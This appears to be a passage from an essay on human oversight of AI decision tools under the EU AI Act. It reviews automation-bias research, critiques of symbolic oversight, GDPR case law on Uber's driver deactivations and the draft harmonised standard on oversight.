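Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. No real AI was involved, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experimenters also chose the 30% error rate, so it can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's system would mislead its radiologists.

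Later trials used real language models and found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that also used planted errors. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which version of the advice each participant had received.

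Physicians who received only correct recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. Both groups had correct advice on the other three, so the drop on the affected cases was probably about twice as large, nearly 30 percentage points. All participants had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

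Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than those an AI makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied doctors using an AI assistant without planting errors in its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. A computer decided at random whether the doctor would see live suggestions from the assistant. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and they included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

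Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison group, because doctors can reach the same wrong answer as the AI without seeing its advice. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the assistant, and in 38.8% where it ran hidden in the background. On these figures, about 70% of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both doctors and the AI. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the study neither establishes nor rules out over-reliance.

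In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right in 62.5% of cases when their support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. The paper describes this gap as characteristic of automation bias, but some of it could instead reflect harder cases, if the tool tended to fail on those.

The Spanish result is encouraging about AI assistance overall, but it comes from only 13 doctors. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which tilted the comparison in the AI's favour. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Consultations with the assistant also took 10.7% longer, which would matter in a busy practice.

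### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore correct advice, and this can reduce accuracy more than following wrong advice does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

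The physicians therefore gained little from a model that could have helped them a lot. They may have rejected its correct answers, or they may never have seen those answers because they asked it poor questions.

*Beyond AI advice* measures rejection more directly. It combines ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone will be rearrested. People whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while those whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI's was wrong.

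The first situation made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%. In 1,000 decisions, people would therefore miss about 139 chances to correct a wrong answer and abandon about 26 correct ones. In these datasets, stubbornness caused about five times as many errors as deference.

That ratio probably does not apply to every workplace. Someone who has already given an answer may want to defend it, but a recruiter who sees the AI's score before she opens the CV has no answer of her own to defend. This may be one reason the radiologists in the mammography experiment deferred so much more. The order in which an interface shows the evidence and the advice could therefore affect which of the two errors is more common.

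People's ability at the task also affects how well they oversee AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered quiz questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little, some weak teams relied on it too much, and teams of middling ability struck the best balance.

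*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes research in which clinicians' trust in an AI fell sharply after they saw it make a mistake, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. An overseer who has just caught a serious error may therefore reject the next few outputs even if they are correct.

### When people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

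The result depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (effect size 0.54). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

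| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong about one.

Organisations often buy an AI system because it is more accurate than their staff. On average, the experiments suggest that letting staff overrule such a system increases the number of errors. Letting them overrule it may still reduce harm if the errors they catch are worse than the ones they add, but most of the experiments did not weight errors by severity. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

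Later work suggests that the average partly reflects how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials and no practice. Only ten studies gave feedback on whether an answer had been right in any of their conditions, so participants in the others had little opportunity to learn where the AI tended to fail.

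When people received both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. An explanation may help mainly when people can check whether it led them to the right answer. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

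Practice alone may not be enough for people to oversee AI well. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, despite using it repeatedly and being told how it worked. The article also describes successful oversight in public administration, where child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. Such staff may know things about a family that are missing from the data.

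Access to extra information may also explain why clinicians can be good at correcting AI-written notes. *For the record* summarises research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking her own dictation knows what she said, so she can tell if the software misheard her, but few loan officers have such a direct way to check a credit score.

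A much smaller audit found the same strength and a related weakness. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes 50 AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts left something out. When the doctors wrote their own notes on those patients, they omitted the same item 58% of the time, so it may have been unimportant. But reviewers generally find omissions harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

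### Two people and a face match

The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is based on the assumption that a second checker improves oversight. *Beyond AI advice* suggests how much a second person might add, although it tested a different kind of double review and none of its datasets involved matching faces.

In a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining answers that people had already given without AI help, and did not try it in a workplace.

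In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, than the usual arrangement, in which one person receives AI advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Even when the usual arrangement included AI explanations, the procedure did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task where people on their own were barely better than chance.

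But the gains came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the usual arrangement. Even when the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person independently gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. As in the Spanish consultations, people often got the same cases wrong as the AI.

The two-person rule for face matches is meant to catch false matches, but it is less effective when both checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. If the same lookalikes fooled both checkers, both would confirm the full 30%. The true figure is probably in between, because a system is likely to confuse people who also look alike to humans.

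The confirmation tree would not satisfy the Act's rule either, because it stops as soon as one person agrees with the AI. If that person has accepted a false match, a second checker is needed to catch it.

Experiments on agreement between AI outputs suggest, by analogy, how much seeing the first checker's verdict could sway a second checker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. People followed the AI more often when the interface showed that the two assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. In the quiz experiment, the share of correct answers that teams abandoned rose from 1.7% to more than 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

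If a colleague's confirmation is similarly persuasive, the second checker should not see it. The organisation could also include pairs of images that the system has classified as different people, so that checkers do not expect every pair to match. However, requiring both checkers to confirm a match means the police lose some genuine leads. If each checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 81% of correct matches pass both checks.

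### From experiments to workplaces

Wrong advice tends to make decisions worse, and expertise reduces the damage without removing it. This pattern transfers to other settings better than the size of the effect, which varies too much for a provider to use a catch rate from a published experiment in its risk file. A hospital that assumed its radiologists would perform like those in the mammography experiment could badly overestimate or underestimate their performance.

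One reason is that the error rates were high. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases for one group in Pakistan, and a hospital would probably reject a system that failed so often. If errors were rarer, fewer patients would receive wrong advice, but overseers might also catch a smaller share of the errors, as people do when they search for rare targets.

Workload may have a similar effect. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, which would save time but miss unexpected errors.

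Experiments also rarely let professionals ask a colleague, order another test or return to a difficult file the next day, as they can at work, and participants usually have no more than a few euros at stake. Some experiments therefore probably underestimate what overseers can do when their employer gives them time.

A single session also cannot show how behaviour changes over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson (2018) which found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A test soon after the tool was introduced would have found more reliance on it than a later test.

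In some jobs, the overseer influences how accurate the AI is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound device that included an AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Seeing the AI's result did not improve the operators' own recommendations on whether to take a biopsy, which were 69.8% correct before and 69.2% after. Five patients is a very small sample, but an experiment that gives every doctor the same stored image would miss the operator's effect on the AI's accuracy.

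AI systems also change, but researchers try to keep them constant during a study. The Spanish team used one version of its assistant throughout, built on GPT-4o and a smaller model from the same family. By the time the results appeared, there were stronger models. Better models may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for overseers to spot. They may also outperform overseers on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made results worse when the AI was better than the person at the task.

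At Jobindex, the selections by recruiters who used the AI's list became fairer over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters had learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top recommendations also became fairer, although nobody had retrained it, possibly because the CVs in the database had changed. Some of the apparent improvement in oversight may therefore be due to a change in the pool of candidates.

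A deployer can separate these effects by recording the overseer's initial decision, the AI's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for clinicians. When the right answer later becomes known, the deployer can count how often the AI corrected the overseer and how often it misled her. Recording all three takes extra time, and asking her to commit to an answer first could make her more reluctant to accept good advice.

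## Is oversight without measured human performance only symbolic?

A bank could meet most of its duties on human oversight without ever finding out how many of its credit tool's mistakes its loan officers catch. Critics think such oversight can do harm, because it makes a risky system look safe and gives the organisation someone to blame when the system fails. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law counts human oversight as a safeguard against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
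2. Oversight protects people only as far as overseers detect errors and correct them.
3. Nobody has to show that they do.
4. A duty of oversight can therefore help a risky system gain acceptance, and shift the blame for its failures to the overseer, while preventing little harm.

The first step comes directly from Article 14. The second leaves out other purposes of oversight. The third is less certain than critics suppose, because the testing duty in Article 9 arguably covers any oversight measure that a provider credits with reducing risk. The fourth depends on how people react when they hear that someone is watching the system.

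A hypothetical example shows how the fourth step could work. A city's caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 4 in every 100 eligible applicants. A new tool would wrongly refuse 6. The city council would normally reject the tool, but approves it because a caseworker will check every refusal. The caseworkers catch one wrong refusal in six, so 5 in 100 eligible applicants are still refused. The checks reduce the tool's errors, but applicants are worse off than before because the council would not have approved the tool without the promise of oversight.

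### Evidence before adoption

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the fullest version of this argument. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green finds that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms well. He also argues that the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security about flawed systems.

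Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never do so. The court had worried about the program's accuracy, which judicial discretion did not improve.

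Green's remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, moves the burden of proof to the agency that wants the algorithm. The agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all. Some uses should be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Algorithm less trustworthy | Algorithm more trustworthy |
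|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Mainly the algorithm |
| Great need for discretion | People only | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the overseers can do their job. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body approved its report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

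Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably now looks too broad. He himself cites a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and recruiters at Jobindex made an AI's selection somewhat fairer. But the mixed results strengthen his case for testing each arrangement, since nobody can tell in advance whether oversight will work in a new one.

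His claim about false security has less evidence to support it. The documents show that agencies, vendors and courts cite human oversight to reassure people, but not that anyone would have rejected the system without it, as the council in the example would have. His proposal is also meant for governments. A private bank has no electorate to approve its credit tool, although it could still produce the evidence.

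Better measurement would not fully satisfy Green either. He argues that if overseers corrected every error in a facial recognition system, critics would find it harder to oppose the surveillance itself. A high hit rate shows that people catch the system's mistakes, but it does not address the objection that the police should not have the system.

### Who takes the blame

In 2020, the public learned that Detroit police had arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they put such a system into use.

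*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish stresses that this can happen without anyone intending it.

Her most detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a clogged pipe. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

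Elish sees the same pattern in coverage of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. She expects it to recur with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. They do point to a problem to look for in the AI Act, a mismatch between blame and control. Article 26 should reduce this mismatch by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support, but it sets no limit on caseload. A recruiter with full authority but only twenty seconds per CV has little control over the result, and the log would still record her approval.

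Measuring performance could protect her. If competent recruiters working at that speed miss four errors in five, she can argue that almost anyone would have missed this one, and that the employer knew it. Green similarly thinks an overseer's accountability should depend on whether people can reasonably be expected to do the task. But the employer could also use her personal results against her, so it matters whether a test evaluates the working conditions or the individual.

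### Distrust by design

In 2023, Johann Laux proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He calls this institutionalised distrust. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for example through elections, courts and the separation of powers. People can then risk trusting officials, because other institutions will limit the damage if the officials turn out to be incompetent or corrupt.

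Laux identifies two weaknesses in overseers: they may lack competence, or they may have the wrong incentives. He considers both the people who can influence a decision before it is final, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, and those who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals body. He then sets out six principles:

- **Justification.** Whoever introduces oversight gives reasons for it and, where workable benchmarks exist, evidence that the overseers are competent.
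- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to settle the matter.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No oversight body holds all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** People can challenge a decision and hold failed oversight to account.
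- **Transparency.** The public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform in tests.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent, but each new auditor has to learn the system. Laux also expects the principles to correct bad incentives more reliably than they correct incompetence. A second checker may deter a corrupt colleague without being any better at recognising a false face match. He points out that two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and suggests that if the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is meant to improve competence, it should require a third person.

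Laux wrote when the Act was still a proposal, and he thought reading a duty to test overseers into it would go too far. He wanted the standards to make providers disclose how well overseers perform. This is less strict than Green's proposal, since a poor result would not by itself block the system. Disclosure would still have given the city council in the example the one figure it lacked. Laux developed the principles mainly for public bodies, though he thinks they could also be useful to private ones.

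Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the charge of symbolism more harshly in *Humanwashing*, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green its products are. They trace the loop to robotics, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path, so in their view the phrase gives little information about what the human does.

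They also describe a legal incentive to use it. The GDPR's restrictions apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a proposed EU AI liability law, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore benefit from mentioning a human without explaining what that person did.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether any research supports the claimed effect. If no effect is evident, they say the oversight is probably humanwashing. They rely partly on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI worsened performance in decision tasks but improved it in creative ones. The paper by Wilson and colleagues is a short argument without new data, and the lack of a study does not prove that a human is useless. A small company may have careful overseers who catch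 many errors, but may never have measured their performance. The charge of humanwashing fits best when an organisation advertises a benefit of human oversight that it has never checked.

### What a catch rate leaves out

One reply to these critics is that catching errors is only part of what oversight is for. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, describe a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly. She learns from him that he is looking after his siblings, and she extends his deadlines. An AI may have graded his work correctly, so her decision to depart from the grade could count as a false override in a test with an answer key, although it is what a caring school would want from her.

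Corrêa and colleagues also link oversight to accountability. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be held liable, but a person can answer for a decision. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan may also feel that dignity requires a human to hear their side and give reasons. The value of such a hearing doesn't depend on what share of a tool's errors the listener catches.

I would be wrong, though, to treat these benefits as automatic.

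A teacher who approves grades without reading them shows no empathy, and an official who cannot change a refusal gives the applicant no real hearing. Oversight meant to provide empathy or a hearing needs different evidence, such as whether applicants could reach the reviewer and how often what they said changed the result.

Accountability can also turn into the problem Elish describes. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge this, calling appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They argue that the deployer's freedom to organise oversight under Article 26 comes with an obligation to identify and test the overseers' tasks. Article 26 doesn't state this obligation, but their argument shows that people who value oversight for reasons other than catching errors may still want it tested.

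Article 14 can partly accommodate these wider purposes. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act names only the prevention of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as a goal of oversight, not human autonomy. But dignity is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider could argue that a fair hearing serves the article's purpose. That argument would not help the maker of a surgical robot, because patients mainly need someone to stop the robot in time.

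A second reply is that a duty to make oversight possible has value even if nobody measures the results. Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight typically requires someone to be in a position to intervene, but that this is not enough without capacity, information and authority. Three Mile Island supports their view, because the operators could shut off pumps but could not see the water level. A design duty like Article 14's would have given an inspector grounds to object to that control room before the accident, without any statistics on operators' hit rates. This is a good reason to keep the duty, but it does not entitle a provider to claim that the resulting oversight removes most of the risk.

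Measured oversight can also be symbolic. A provider could seed its tests with obvious errors, train overseers to spot them and publish a high hit rate every year. It could also test only for errors with an undisputed answer and neglect unfairness, which is harder to score. Laux warns that written justifications can make value judgements seem more certain than they are, since people agree that deaths are bad far more readily than they agree on what makes a decision fair. A poor test may reassure people more than no test would, because it produces a number. But outsiders can examine a published test and criticise it for using easy errors, which they cannot do with an untested assurance.

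Finally, defenders can argue that oversight is one safeguard among several. If good data and careful design reduce a tool's errors to 2 in 1,000, overseers who catch only a quarter of them leave 1.5 in 1,000, so the errors they miss matter little. Green would partly agree, since he wants agencies to improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. This argument works only if the provider can justify the 2 in 1,000 figure without relying on the overseers.

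### Real and token review under the GDPR

European courts and regulators already have to decide whether a human took a real part in a decision or only clicked a button. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The question arises because an organisation can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision.

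Corrêa and colleagues report that 2018 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, treats oversight as meaningful if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision". According to Green, the group and the UK's data protection regulator also expected reviewers to consider all the relevant information, and warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often.

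How often a reviewer agrees with the system is easy to count but is a poor guide to the quality of the review. Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first overrides a recommendation only when she is certain, and the second overrides one in five at random.

| | Careful officer | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 99% | 80% |
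| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 190 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 230 |

A regulator who looked only at agreement would suspect the careful officer of rubber-stamping.

Courts have looked at how the review worked. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber explained that software flagged suspicious activity, a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court found meaningful human intervention based on this explanation. In a case that month against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021)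 describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's deactivations on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises its reasoning. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and decided on the basis of that conversation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had based the decisions solely on automated processing. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

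*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the appeal court decided three cases about Uber and Ola that day and largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. The important difference for human oversight is that the district court accepted a description of the procedure in 2021, while the appeal court wanted signs that the procedure had made a difference. That is close to what Wilson and colleagues ask for. But the missing figures concerned conversations with drivers, and a team that spoke to every driver might still have wrongly deactivated many of them.

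In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond the final human approval to how far a loan decision depended on an automated score. Corrêa and colleagues report that, in an earlier case on airline passenger data, the court required member states to give the officials who review automated matches "clear and precise rules".

These rulings depended on whether the reviewer had authority, information and guidance, and whether the review could change the result, not on how many errors the reviewer caught. Corrêa and colleagues add time and training, without which a reviewer cannot properly assess an output. Leaving out error rates makes sense for Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns whether a machine decided alone. A loan officer who studies every file and still misses most of the tool's mistakes has taken part in the decisions, but could fail a test of whether people can "effectively"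 oversee the tool under Article 14. Passing the GDPR test is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

The largest recent penalty adds little on the quality of human review, because the regulator found that no human was involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In a separate collective action, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention.

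To help organisations before they end up in court, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced practical guidance on meaningful human intervention in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), with loan and job applications as examples. Respondents to the consultation asked for clearer definitions, more practical examples and clarity about the document's legal status, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Some suggested that an organisation's data protection officer could help monitor whether human intervention is meaningful.

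The authority comes closest to checking outcomes in its advice on automated risk selection, in which software picks out people for an official to examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) considers this permissible without a specific law if the organisation investigates and addresses the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassesses it periodically, and has a person meaningfully assess each case. In a letter to the Dutch Tax Administration, the authority repeated that the organisation must check periodically whether discrimination still occurs. If the Tax Administration ran that check on both the software's selections and the inspectors' final decisions, it would learn whether the inspectors reduce discrimination, increase it or leave it unchanged.

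## What does the European standard on human oversight ask for?

Article 14 sets no numerical threshold for how well overseers must perform, and the Amsterdam courts did not ask for one when they examined Uber's human reviewers. A harmonised standard could supply a threshold, or at least a method for setting one. Many providers will probably treat the standard as the legal duty, because following it brings a presumption of conformity once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

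The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, went out for public comment in summer 2026. It has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", although Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. The Commission's instructions to the standards bodies allow either a strict or a weak version of that clause.

### What the Commission requested

The European Commission's current standardisation request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Its general rules require the standards to contain enough technical detail to ensure compliance with the Act. "Where applicable", a standard must also include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance.

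The much shorter passage on human oversight requires only specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. Under the next passage, on accuracy, standards must make providers select and declare accuracy metrics and levels, measure them reliably and validate that they are effective. The Commission could have required the same for overseers, for instance by making providers declare a hit rate and a false override rate. A standard with no measure of human performance could arguably satisfy the oversight passage as written.

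The general rules also refer to specific instructions on sector-specific standards for human oversight, but the passage on oversight contains none. This reference may be left over from an earlier version. The committee may still write separate rules for areas such as recruitment and surgery, but it does not have to.

Much therefore depends on the words "where applicable". Airports already test screeners with fictitious weapons, and psychologists have an established way to score hits and false alarms, so a provider would have a weak argument for saying that test methods do not apply to oversight because people differ too much. A better argument is that standards must take the state of the art into account, which the request defines as accepted good practice that need not include research that is still experimental. On that definition, a standard would not have to prescribe the traffic-light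 cue that Qazi and colleagues tried on 72 physicians, but this would hardly justify omitting all tests that use known errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI. The definition also limits what this proposal can achieve, because a finding could be current for years before it counts as accepted good practice.

A standard that covers only part of a requirement gives a presumption of conformity only for that part. The annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act must identify what is missing. But the drafters write this annex themselves, so it will not list a gap they have overlooked or deny.

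The 2025 decision replaced a request that the European Commission issued in May 2023, before the Act was final. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) had already included human oversight. The main changes appear in a January 2025 draft of the new decision, the Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025).

| | 2023 request | 2025 request |
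|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support "Union policy on artificial intelligence" | Support the AI Act itself |
| Legal text behind the requirements | The proposed Act | The adopted Act |
| Deadline | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
| Expiry | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

The January draft and the adopted decision list the same ten areas. The draft described the work as the first attempt, building on product safety law, to develop detailed test methods for high-risk AI, in particular for risks to fundamental rights. The adopted decision says only that the matters are "technically complex and novel". The draft explains the difficulty better, because engineers have much more experience testing physical safeguards, such as machine guards, than testing whether a recruiter notices discrimination.

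The January draft also asked for criteria to judge the competence of the people who carry out conformity assessments, but the adopted version dropped this. The omission may matter more for human oversight than for requirements such as logging, because an assessor who has to interpret a study of overseers needs to know why 50 errors give a less certain result than 369.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had set higher expectations in its 2024 paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The JRC accepts that no standard can prescribe the right oversight measures for every system. It expects the standard to regulate how providers choose, implement and test those measures, and to produce "verifiable outcomes". It also expects the standard to define the criteria for testing how well the measures prevent and minimise risks, "involving natural persons as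 required".

This is close to the outcome reading of Article 14. In its passage on risk management, the JRC similarly expects providers to show, through tests with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures against risk work. But the brief does not bind CEN and CENELEC, and "as required" leaves open when a test must involve people. The JRC also warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be counterproductive.

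### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write standards on AI. It missed the deadline of April 2025. In June, the Commission formally extended the deadline to a date only ten weeks away, and the committee missed that too. The JRC had reported in 2024 that the committee's members found it hard to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover.

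In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, which CEN and CENELEC did not name in their announcement. The committee's working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. National standards bodies and outsiders could respond in the public enquiry that follows. If the outcome is positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version of the standard.

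Postponing the comments could affect whether the standard requires meaningful tests. If a psychologist pointed out in September 2026 that the clause on automation bias should also count false overrides, the comment might be correct and still have no effect on the text that providers use in December 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a somewhat softer plan. The calendar that JTC 21 presented at its Copenhagen meeting still included phases for resolving comments, though with strict time limits.

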